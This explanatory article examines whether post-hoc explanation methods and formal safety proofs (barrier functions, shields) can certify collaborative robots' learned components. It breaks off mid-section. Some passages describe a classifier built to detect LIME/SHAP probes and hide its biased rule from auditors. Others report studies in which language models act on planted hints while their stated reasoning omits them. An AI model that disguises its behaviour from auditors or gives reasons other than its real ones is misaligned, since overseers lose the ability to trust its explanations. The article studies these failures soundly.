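# Combining Explanation Methods with Symbolic Safety Guarantees for Certifiable Robot Safety Reasoning

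## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

A collaborative robot works next to people, with no fence in between. For example, a robot arm might share an assembly bench with a worker and pass her parts. A model trained on recordings of human movement predicts where her hand will go over the next second or two, so the arm can steer around it instead of stopping every time it comes near. Even if the predictions are usually good, nobody can trace how the model arrives at them, so it is hard to convince an outside inspector that the arm will stay safe when a prediction is wrong.

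One proposed remedy is to combine methods that explain what a trained model does with mathematical proofs that a machine keeps to a safety rule. This is a research direction, not an established method. The researchers who proposed it described it in one sentence, so a reader has to work out what it could mean before judging whether it would help.

### The terms

The hand predictor is a generative model, which learns the probability distribution behind its training data and can then produce new examples from it. Here, the new examples are movements that could plausibly follow the ones it has just received. The proposal comes from *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems* (Khan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which covers several families of generative models. These include diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise step by step into realistic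 data and are a common choice for predicting movement, and large language models, which generate text.

A language-model planner is a large language model that turns an instruction, say "clear the bench and hand me the small screwdriver", into a sequence of robot actions. It may also have to judge whether an action is dangerous, such as carrying a blade past someone's face. "Generative safety reasoning" means using generative models to foresee hazards, judge actions or plan safe behaviour.

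A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces without changing the model. For the hand predictor, it might be a picture that marks the elbow and shoulder as the joints that mattered most, or a short rule that roughly imitates the model. Built-in interpretability means that people can read the model's decision steps directly, as they can with a small decision tree. The difference matters because post-hoc explanations may not match the real reasons for an output and may even hide faults in the decision process, as Michel--Délétie and Sarker warn in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what really produced the output.

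The other side of the proposal is the specification, which is the rule that a proof is about, written in logic or mathematics. For the bench, the rule could be that at every moment the arm is either at least 0.2 m from the hand or standing still. If d is the distance in metres and v is the arm's speed, the rule is "always (d ≥ 0.2 or v = 0)".

A symbolic safety guarantee is a proof, from stated rules and a stated model of the world, that a described harm cannot occur or stays below a given probability. In a toy version for the bench, we assume the hand never moves faster than 2 m/s, the arm never moves faster than 0.5 m/s, and the arm needs at most 0.2 s to stop, including sensing time. In that time the gap d can shrink by at most (2 + 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5 m. A controller therefore satisfies the specification if it starts braking as soon as d falls to 0.7 m and keeps the arm still until d is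 above 0.7 m again.

Real systems use more complex methods for the same purpose, such as control barrier functions and shields. A control barrier function is a function of the robot's state, and the controller keeps its value non-negative so that the robot stays inside a safe set. A shield is a component that blocks actions whose risk of breaking the specification is too high. Both the toy proof and the real ones guarantee safety only if their assumptions hold. If the worker lunges at 3 m/s, or a box hides her hand from the camera, she can get hurt even though the derivation is valid.

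That proof does not use the hand predictor, so the arm follows the rule whether the predictor is good, bad or absent. The predictor only helps the arm avoid unnecessary stops.

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets stated safety requirements. For industrial robots, these are typically the requirements of standards such as ISO 10218. A proof can be evidence for that decision but can't replace it, because somebody still has to judge whether the proof's assumptions hold in the actual factory.

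### One sentence in a review of 103 studies

Khan and colleagues published their review in the journal *Sensors* in March 2026. They started from 1,134 records and kept 103 studies on generative models and safety in human–robot collaboration. Of these, 24 report experiments on physical robots, 55 report simulations, and 24 are conceptual frameworks with no quantitative test.

The proposal appears in the paper's discussion of transparency. According to the paper, generative models have become good at predicting unsafe paths and near-misses, but they are black boxes, and safety certification requires decisions that someone can trace and justify. It describes models that combine explainable AI with symbolic safety guarantees as "becoming widely accepted as a primary research direction" towards certifiable generative safety reasoning.

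Khan and colleagues make the proposal in that one sentence, without defining the phrase, citing a source or describing a worked system. In a summary table near the end of the same discussion, they restate the idea as the integration of explainable AI and "symbolic reasoning layers". There they cite a review of how people and robots take products apart together and a paper on language models and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) for robot safety.

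The change of wording matters because a guarantee requires a proof about the robot's movements. A symbolic reasoning layer is a component that works with explicit facts and rules. A robot can use one to look up that knives are sharp without anybody having proved anything about how it moves.

### Whether the direction is widely accepted

The best available check is a much larger review, *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, July 2026). It analyses 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that use symbols (rules, decision trees, logic, programs) to explain or constrain deep neural networks. It groups the studies by when the symbols are introduced. Extraction derives rules from a network after training, so it is a form of post-hoc explanation. Injection adds rules during training. Hybrids run a symbolic reasoning step as part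 of computing each output.

| Approach | Studies 2020–2022 | Studies 2023–June 2025 | Total since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 37 | 35 | 79 |
| Injection | 18 | 42 | 71 |
| Hybrid | 46 | 69 | 123 |

These counts partly support Khan and colleagues. Researchers combine symbols and neural networks more often than they used to, and the growth is in designs that build the symbols in.

The counts, though, mostly cover work on explanation. Stan and colleagues left out a family of techniques that computes bounds on a network's behaviour, because its main purpose is to certify robustness, not to explain. This is reasonable for a review of explanation, but it excludes some of the work that would supply the guarantees in the proposal. They also found that only a minority of the studies explicitly link their methods to policy or risk controls.

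Injection usually does not guarantee that the network will follow the rules. The standard method trains the network to minimise L + λL_sym, where L is the ordinary error on the task, L_sym measures how badly the outputs violate the rules, and λ sets how much the violations count. A larger λ improves compliance, sometimes by reducing accuracy. It does not rule out violations, because a lower task error can still outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule. Stan and colleagues themselves say that only hard constraints, or constraints in the architecture, can ensure that a rule holds.

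They list only four examples for robotics and autonomous systems. One constrains the updates of a robot's policy during reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to make learning safer. The others deal with movement segments that people can read and edit, reconstructing an object as a person hands it over, and estimating the position of transparent objects. None of these could reasonably be called a certified explanation of safety reasoning.

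The older review by Michel--Delétie and Sarker found an even greater imbalance. They searched leading conferences from 2021 and 2022 for papers that combined neural and symbolic methods for trustworthy AI, and found 54. Of these, 52 were about interpretability, one was about fairness and one was about safety. Some of that gap comes from labels, since they excluded papers mainly about robustness and suspect that safety work is often labelled as robustness.

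Khan and colleagues describe work on explainability and certification as still at an initial stage. Only a few of the 103 studies in their corpus included any measure of explainability or user trust.

Khan and colleagues name nobody who accepts the idea, so they haven't supported their claim that it is widely accepted. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that building symbols into neural networks to explain them is a growing line of research. Joining those explanations to safety proofs for robots looks rare. This doesn't mean researchers reject the idea, because people can agree on a direction well before many of them work on it. Stan and colleagues also searched only highly ranked AI journals and conferences, so they may have missed robotics papers published elsewhere.

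### Why the review's figures need care

Khan and colleagues describe one system that has at least the safety guarantees, one half of the proposed combination. A diffusion model predicts a worker's joint angles two seconds ahead, software converts the predictions into minimum distances, and a controller with a control barrier function chooses motions that keep to those distances. In a test with 18 participants and a UR5 arm (a common collaborative robot), they report 32% fewer near-misses than with a baseline controller and 40% less force on contact. Their section on certification presents this system as a demonstration that barrier functions can supply safety certificates for learned components.

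Khan and colleagues credit the 32% to entry 36 in their reference list, a survey of multimodal human–robot interaction in manufacturing. They treat it as a survey themselves when they compare earlier reviews. Elsewhere they credit the same figure to entry 39, a paper on interaction planning whose title mentions neither diffusion models nor barrier functions. None of the 81 titles in the list fits the system they describe.

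Two of the proposal's tables describe six representative systems in detail, but all six reference numbers lead to works whose titles don't match the descriptions. One table also attributes a 1.8-point gain in user trust, measured by questionnaire, to a study that the other table lists as simulation only.

A renumbering error late in editing seems the most likely cause, because two of the six descriptions fit titles elsewhere in the list. The full list of 103 studies is in a supplementary file, and the diffusion system may well exist. But a reader can't trace the 32% to its experiment, so neither that figure nor the 40% should count as evidence until someone identifies the study. The review is still usable for its proposals and for a rough picture of the field.

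Even if the 32% figure were confirmed, it would be little evidence for or against the proposal, because the pipeline Khan and colleagues describe has a predictor and a safety controller but nothing that explains either of them.

### Three things the phrase could mean

An engineer building the combination could reasonably start by explaining the guarantee. When the arm brakes, a screen shows the worker that her hand came within 0.7 m, the distance at which the rule requires braking. The explanation and the proof both concern this braking rule. The explanation can be exactly right because the rule on the screen is the rule that stopped the arm, but it doesn't explain the predictor.

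A logician would more likely think of proving the explanation. Suppose a post-hoc method reports that the model forecast a reach towards the parts tray because of the worker's elbow angle and shoulder direction. A proof could show that, with those two inputs fixed, the forecast stays "tray" whatever values the other inputs take. The explanation and the proof again concern the same object, which is now the model's output. The proof would show that the explanation is true but not that the worker is safe, because the model can forecast "tray" for the proven reasons while her hand is moving towards the gripper. Stan and colleagues list the verification of explanations among the areas that still need development.

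In the loosest reading of the proposal, an explainer and a safety check run side by side on the same robot. The explainer shows which joints are important to the predictor, and the safety check applies a braking rule to the arm. Each may be useful; an engineer could use the explanation to find out why the arm keeps swerving for no apparent reason. But the explanation is about the predictor and the guarantee is about the arm's motion, so neither supports the other.

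The test is whether the explanation and the guarantee are about the same object. If they aren't, the two methods have little in common beyond being applied to the same robot.

Khan and colleagues never choose between these readings, but most of the text around the proposal fits the side-by-side one. They assign interpretability to what they call cognitive safety, the worker's ability to understand and anticipate the robot. They assign barrier functions and force limits to mechanical safety, which they describe as independent of the AI's reasoning. Their sketch of a future certification toolchain also lists "explainability audits" as one item, next to runtime safety checks. The side-by-side design is a sensible way to build a robot, but it fits poorly with their stated aim of certifiable generative safety *reasoning*, because an inspector could certify the robot's braking but the proof would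 not cover its reasoning.

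## What explanations of a trained model show

To certify the hand predictor's reasoning, an inspector would first need a true account of it. Post-hoc methods offer four kinds of account: feature scores, surrogates, counterfactuals and, for language models, the model's own written reasoning. Each kind is suited to a different question, and people often mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

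A toy model helps to distinguish them. A robot stops if (human near AND human moving) OR sensor fault, where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A person is now moving nearby and the sensors work, so near = 1, moving = 1 and fault = 0, and the robot stops. Suppose a trained model contains this rule, and an engineer can run the model but can't read the rule.

### Feature scores

A feature score measures how much one input contributed to one output. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), calculates these scores with a formula from game theory. It treats the inputs as players who join a team one after another, and scores each player by the average change in the team's result when that player joins.

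Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set S keep their actual values and the rest vary at random. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, build the score of input j from the differences that j makes to v:

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before j.

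Assume that the robot's three inputs vary independently and that each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The averages are then:

| Inputs held at their actual values | Average output v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| near = 1 | 3/4 |
| moving = 1 | 3/4 |
| fault = 0 | 1/4 |
| near = 1, moving = 1 | 1 |
| near = 1, fault = 0 | 1/2 |
| moving = 1, fault = 0 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

The score of near is

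1/3 × (3/4 − 5/8) + 1/6 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 7/24.

Moving has the same role in the rule, so it also gets 7/24. The score of fault is

1/3 × (1/4 − 5/8) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = −5/24.

The three scores add up to 9/24, or 3/8, which is the actual output minus the average output (1 − 5/8). Researchers call a method complete if its scores always add up to this difference.

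The score of −5/24 is negative because fault = 0 makes a stop less likely on average, over situations in which the other inputs are still open. It is easy to misread the score as showing that a fault would have made a difference here, but while a moving person is near, the robot stops with or without a fault. The score correctly measures an average effect, which may not be what the engineer had in mind.

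Three inputs give only eight sets to average over. A hand predictor with 60 input numbers would have 2^60 sets, about 10^18, so the software estimates the scores from a sample of them.

For images, a saliency map gives every pixel a score and shows the scores as a heat map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly.

### Surrogates, counterfactuals and stated reasoning

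A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the complex one. It answers the question of which readable model behaves almost the same way. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does this in the neighbourhood of a single input. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME makes many slightly changed copies x′ of the input x, runs the complex model f on them, and looks for the linear model g that minimises

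Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g).

The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to x, and Ω(g) penalises a g that uses many inputs. The coefficients of g serve as feature scores, so LIME belongs to both kinds. Slack and colleagues fit the common version of SHAP into the same scheme, with different π and Ω.

A surrogate can also cover the whole model. An engineer could fit a small decision tree to the hand predictor's forecasts over all recorded reaches, which is one form of the extraction that Stan and colleagues counted in their review. A tree that agrees with the predictor on 98 reaches out of 100 may still be a poor guide to safety, because the other two may be the only ones in which the hand went towards the gripper.

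A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The toy robot would not have stopped if near had been 0, or if moving had been 0, and fault appears in neither answer. An engineer can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input, which is a real advantage over a score. What she confirms is a fact about two inputs, though, and it leaves open how the model behaves on others. (She could also note that near = 1 and moving = 1 force a stop whatever the value of fault, which makes them a sufficient reason, an explanation that logicians can prove.)

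Large language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. Unlike the other methods, it gives reasons in ordinary language. The written steps affect the answer because the model produces each word based on the words before it. But something else in the instruction can change the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

### Maps that ignore the model

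The first well-known warning about faithfulness came from a test of saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change as well.

When layers were randomized, the maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. However many layers were random, the maps stayed the same for Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and for Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. Integrated gradients adds up gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one. Its signed scores lost their correlation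 with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned its shape.

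They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without any training or model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. An edge detector would trace the outline of a worker's hand, so a heat map that does the same may reassure an inspector without showing that the robot's vision model uses the hand.

Researchers still use the test but trust it less on its own. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Yona and Greenfeld found in 2021 that its results depend on the data, so the test alone can't settle which of two methods is better. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a newer kind of image classifier, and the maps did change strongly. Passing the test doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

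### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues asked whether someone could deliberately hide a model's real behaviour from LIME and SHAP. Both methods probe a model with altered inputs, many of which don't look like real data. The researchers therefore built a classifier that applies a biased rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to inputs that look like probes. A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) learned to tell the two kinds of input apart.

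For COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, the biased rule predicted high risk for African-American defendants and low risk for everyone else. The harmless rule used a made-up feature with no connection to race. Slack and colleagues then checked which feature the explanations ranked highest for defendants the classifier had not seen in training.

LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every one of them. The attack worked less well on SHAP, moving race out of first place for 84% of defendants, and for 67% when the harmless rule used two made-up features. Completeness seems to help, since SHAP has to spread the total over several features when no single one accounts for it. In the attack on SHAP, the two-part classifier also matched the biased rule on only 91% of COMPAS cases and 75% of cases in a dataset about crime in US communities, compared with every case in the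 attack on LIME.

A robot maker probably has less reason to cheat than Slack and colleagues' imagined lender or court supplier, but the weakness matters even without cheating. If LIME changes a worker's joint angles at random, many of the resulting poses are physically impossible. The hand predictor was not trained on such poses, so its output on them is close to arbitrary, and LIME builds the explanation from those outputs. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, report the same problem for language models, where altered prompts can be so unnatural that the resulting scores are unfaithful.

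The attack works only while the classifier can distinguish probes from real data, so a defence must make them harder to distinguish, for example by using more realistic probes. Researchers are still developing defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) is one of the recent proposals.

### What a score leaves open

Even a faithfully computed score may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods are complete and linear. Linear means that when a model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

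A case with one input shows how the proof works. Two models convert the distance to the worker's hand into a braking force between 0 and 1. Both give 0.8 at a distance of 0.5 m, and both average 0.5 over the baseline data. By completeness, the score is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both. Yet the first model brakes harder as the hand comes closer, while the second brakes more gently. This is possible because each model's outputs at distances far from 0.5 m can bring its average to 0.5. Linearity extends the construction to models with many inputs.

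Now suppose a user wants to decide from the scores alone which of two such behaviours a model has. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's worst-case chances of being right when the model has one behaviour and when it has the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which meets this limit. The theorem applies only when the inputs can take many values and the class of models is flexible enough to include simple bent lines, as ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't apply to the toy robot, because the robot has only three yes-or-no inputs.

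A worst case can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, which found similar failures in practice. On each of eight standard datasets (five tabular and three image), they trained ten networks and computed scores for 20 test examples. They then used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

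Günther and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 by asking how an explanation changes the set of functions that a model might be, given what the user already knows. They call an explanation informative if it makes this set less complex, where complexity measures roughly how well the set can fit random noise. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that it is a decision tree. SHAP becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow, and counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the function can change.

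The toy robot's model is extremely simple. Of the yes-or-no rules on three inputs, 128 stop the robot when near = 1, moving = 1 and fault = 0, and only one of those has the scores 7/24, 7/24 and −5/24. An engineer who knew that the model was a yes-or-no rule on these inputs could therefore identify it from one prediction and three scores, but nobody has such a short list of candidates for a diffusion model.

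Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" for auditing unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This is a little too strong, because an explanation that is uninformative in their sense can still rule out many functions, as long as those that remain are, as a group, just as flexible as before. But an inspector needs to draw conclusions about inputs nobody has tried, and for that purpose their definition seems about right. To fix the problem, they suggest providing an explanation that holds for a whole region around the input.

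Retraining a model can also change how an explanation ranks its features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, point out that when two inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on either one, so a ranking that is true to each model has to differ between models. In 68% of 77 public datasets, they found that retraining with a new random seed reversed the order of some features. Averaging the scores over at least 25 models brought reversals below 1%, but required declaring ties between interchangeable features.

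The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and the survey is more useful. The survey comes from a preprint by independent researchers who misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist (SHAP has both), so the 68% figure is worth checking. The mechanism is still plausible, because elbow and shoulder angles move together during a reach. After a software update, the most important joint could switch from elbow to shoulder while the forecasts stay as good, and both explanations could be faithful.

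### Reasons that a language model leaves out

Researchers test a model's stated reasoning by adding something that may influence its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, then looked at the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

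Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained almost none of the difference.

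The improvement over 2025 may be smaller than it looks. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and the rate at which it acknowledged hints rose from 39% to 74.8%, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was more lenient. A second method of judging the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and no one labelled a sample by hand to check which method was more accurate. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the differences between hints are more interesting. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from an illicit look at the answer key, but only 53.9% of those giving a professor's opinion and 35.5% of those appealing to an earlier answer.

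Those last two are common in a workshop. A worker may tell the robot that her supervisor considers the blade safe to hand over, or that the robot handed it over yesterday. If Young's results carry over to planning, the planner could act on such a remark but give a different reason.

A rough keyword count found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A display that shows a worker only the planner's final message would leave out most of these mentions.

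*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids the artificial setup of planted hints and looks for contradictions, such as a model arguing for the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite ones. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on this test but were not entirely faithful.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion using a different measure. One model answers a question, for example about a heart patient, and explains its answer. A second model reads the explanation and predicts the first model's answer about a slightly different patient. The explanations improved these predictions for every model in the study. They also seemed to contain information that an outside observer could not have worked out.

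The two findings are compatible because explanations can improve predictions on average and still omit, in a particular case, the one remark that changed the answer. The average matters most for understanding a planner in general, but a safety inspector has more reason to worry about the omission.

One way around the problem is to compute the answer from the explanation itself. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. The program is then a faithful account of how the answer was produced, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program. The method also only suits problems that a program can express.

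### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. As Slack and colleagues summarise her view, post-hoc explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model, and they present correlations instead of the original computation.

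Rudin's argument is strongest against surrogates. A readable surrogate that agrees with the model everywhere could replace it, and one that disagrees somewhere gives a wrong explanation there, possibly without anyone knowing where. Feature scores avoid this dilemma because a score can be a true summary of the model without being a replacement for it. But the results of Bilodeau and Günther and their colleagues show that we may learn little about a complex model from such a summary, which supports Rudin on different grounds.

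The usual objection to models that people can understand by design is that they perform worse. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, write that such models are often too simple to interpret complex data accurately. Post-hoc methods let developers keep the more accurate model. But Baker and Xiang's list of understandable models includes some exceptions, such as generalised additive models, which add up one curve per input and can capture nonlinear relationships. Since understandable models are not always less accurate, a developer should measure the loss of accuracy before assuming it.

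Models also become harder to read as they grow. Baker and Xiang note that a linear model becomes harder to interpret with every added variable, and a forest of decision trees with every added tree. A decision tree with 4,000 branches is too large to interpret in practice, even though decision trees are considered interpretable by design.

For a collaborative robot, Rudin's advice seems right for the part that decides when to brake. The braking rule at the bench is short, and there is no good reason to implement it as a neural network. The advice is much less convincing for the hand predictor, because small models do poorly at tasks like forecasting a whole arm's motion over two seconds from a stream of joint positions. A black box is reasonable there, since the braking proof doesn't use its forecasts.

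### Using explanations to find faults

Even if nobody can confirm that an explanation is faithful to the model, it may still help an engineer who treats it as a guess. Suppose the arm keeps swerving when one particular worker is at the bench, and SHAP gives a high score to the colour of that worker's gloves. The engineer can change the colour in the recordings and run the predictor again, losing only an hour if the guess is wrong. If the forecast changes, she has found a fault, whether or not the score was faithful.

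There is some evidence that this works. Lee and colleagues list studies in which researchers used scores for individual words to find the text that had poisoned a prompt and to identify biases in a language model. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can also help people monitor a model as long as it correlates with dangerous behaviour, even if it doesn't mirror the computation. However, Günther and colleagues count debugging among the uses in which local explanations have proved difficult to apply. An explanation must also depend on the model to be useful as a guess. Guided Backpropagation produces the same map for a trained network and one with random weights, so it can't reveal a fault in what the network learned.

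Sometimes the engineer can skip the explanation and test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a watermark that covers ten pixels, in a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%. That many runs is feasible in simulation, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

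An explanation that shows nothing suspicious is much harder to use, because it gives the engineer nothing to test. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42. After Slack and colleagues disguised the classifier, LIME gave race a weight of 0.0, although the classifier still decided by race alone.

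## What a symbolic safety guarantee promises and how it can be explained

A proof isn't vulnerable to the trick that Slack and colleagues played on LIME, because it doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. It covers every case that its model of the world allows, and no others. Every symbolic safety guarantee therefore has a conditional form:

If the model of the world is right and the facts fed into it are true, then the specification holds.

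In the braking proof for the bench, the model consisted of two top speeds and a stopping time, and the fact was the measured distance to the worker's hand. A good explanation of a guarantee would help an inspector check the "if" part by naming the rule that made the arm brake and the assumptions and measurements the rule depended on.

Control barrier functions suit continuous movement, while shields suit a finite list of situations and actions. Both work as safety filters. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines a safety filter as a monitor that checks each command, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for overriding commands that fail the check. The robot stays safe from one moment to the next if it starts in a state where the fallback works and the filter rejects every failing command.

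### Control barrier functions

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a robot by the equation

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state (for instance positions and speeds) and u is the command. The function f gives the change that happens without any command, and g gives the effect of the command. An engineer then chooses a function h that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe, so the safe set is

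C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo found that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h never decreases at the set's edge. The modern barrier condition also covers the inside of the set:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is h's rate of change under the command u. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly far from the edge, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. If every state has at least one available command that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function.

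The simplest α multiplies h by a positive number called the gain, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this form. With a gain of c, h can't fall below h(0)e^(−ct), which approaches zero but never crosses it, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

The planner's command k(x) may violate the condition. The filter then sends the command u that solves a small optimisation problem:

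minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to the barrier condition.

A command that already meets the condition passes through unchanged, and the filter replaces any other command with the nearest one that does.

Suppose the worker's hand is resting on the bench and the arm is moving straight towards it at speed u. The arm must stay 0.2 m away, so h = d − 0.2, and h falls at the rate u. With a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes

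u ≤ d − 0.2.

The planner commands a speed of 0.5 m/s. At a distance of 0.8 m the limit is 0.6 m/s, so the filter leaves the speed unchanged. At 0.5 m the limit is 0.3 m/s, and the filter slows the arm to that speed. With a gain of 2, the filter would only start to slow the arm at 0.45 m. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) gives engineers one such parameter to set how aggressively the filter intervenes.

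If the hand moves towards the arm at 2 m/s, the condition at 0.5 m becomes u ≤ 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, so the arm would have to retreat at 1.7 m/s. Its top speed is 0.5 m/s, so the optimisation problem has no solution. A higher gain would help at this distance but not close to the edge, so d − 0.2 isn't a control barrier function with these speeds. The arm can't keep its distance from a hand that is four times as fast, which is why the specification for the bench ends with "or v = 0". Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety and motor limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear systems, they derive tests that can establish in advance where the problem has a solution.

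The "if" part can fail in other ways. The requirements in *Physical AI* (2026) include a safe starting state, a valid barrier and model of the movement, consistent timing, fresh estimates of the state, and justified bounds on the errors in those estimates. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of the safe set. The barrier condition then helps the system recover, because a negative h makes the right side positive, so h has to rise. This is useful when a drone drifts out of its corridor, but less useful when an arm has already hit someone.

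Wabersich and colleagues assume that disturbances are limited in size. They also offer a learned approximation of their filter for computers too slow to run the exact one, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. An engineer who installs the approximation therefore needs a new argument for its safety.

### Explaining a correction

This kind of filter is easy to explain when it involves one hand and one distance, because the barrier condition is short enough to display on a screen. A real arm has several moving parts that must avoid the worker's hands, forearms and head, and each pairing of an arm part with a body part adds a condition. When the arm swerves, the worker may reasonably ask which condition was responsible.

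The optimisation already contains the answer. A constraint is active if the corrected command only just satisfies it. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) works out which constraints are active in which regions of the state space and gives a formula for the command in each region. For the optimisation problem above, the correction is a sum over the active constraints:

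u − k(x) = Σ λ_i b_i,

where b_i is the direction in which constraint i pushes the command, and λ_i ≥ 0 is how hard it pushes. If the worker's hand and forearm both limit the arm, the sum divides the correction between them. Like SHAP scores, the parts add up to the whole, but nobody has to choose a baseline or average over imagined inputs. The division is unique if the active constraints are linearly independent, which the paper assumes.

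Some displays show less than this. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tests a filter on an undertrained driving policy in four traffic scenarios, with five 30-second runs of each. Without the filter, the policy caused on average 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in the four scenarios, and with the filter it caused none. The paper's figures show the proposed and corrected actions as two arrows, which differ whenever the filter intervenes. A viewer can see that the car turned away from the left boundary but has to guess why.

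An explanation can also be necessary when nothing unsafe has happened. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses undesired resting points and endless loops in systems with such filters. An arm that has to fetch a screw from behind the worker's hand might stop permanently in front of the hand. The worker would probably think the arm was broken, even though it was following its rule.

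### How a shield calculates risk

A shield needs a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions. For every state s and action a, this model gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking a in s leads to state s′.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state as the lowest probability of breaking the specification within the next n steps that any way of acting can achieve. The risk of an action is then the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

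risk(s, a, n) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, n − 1).

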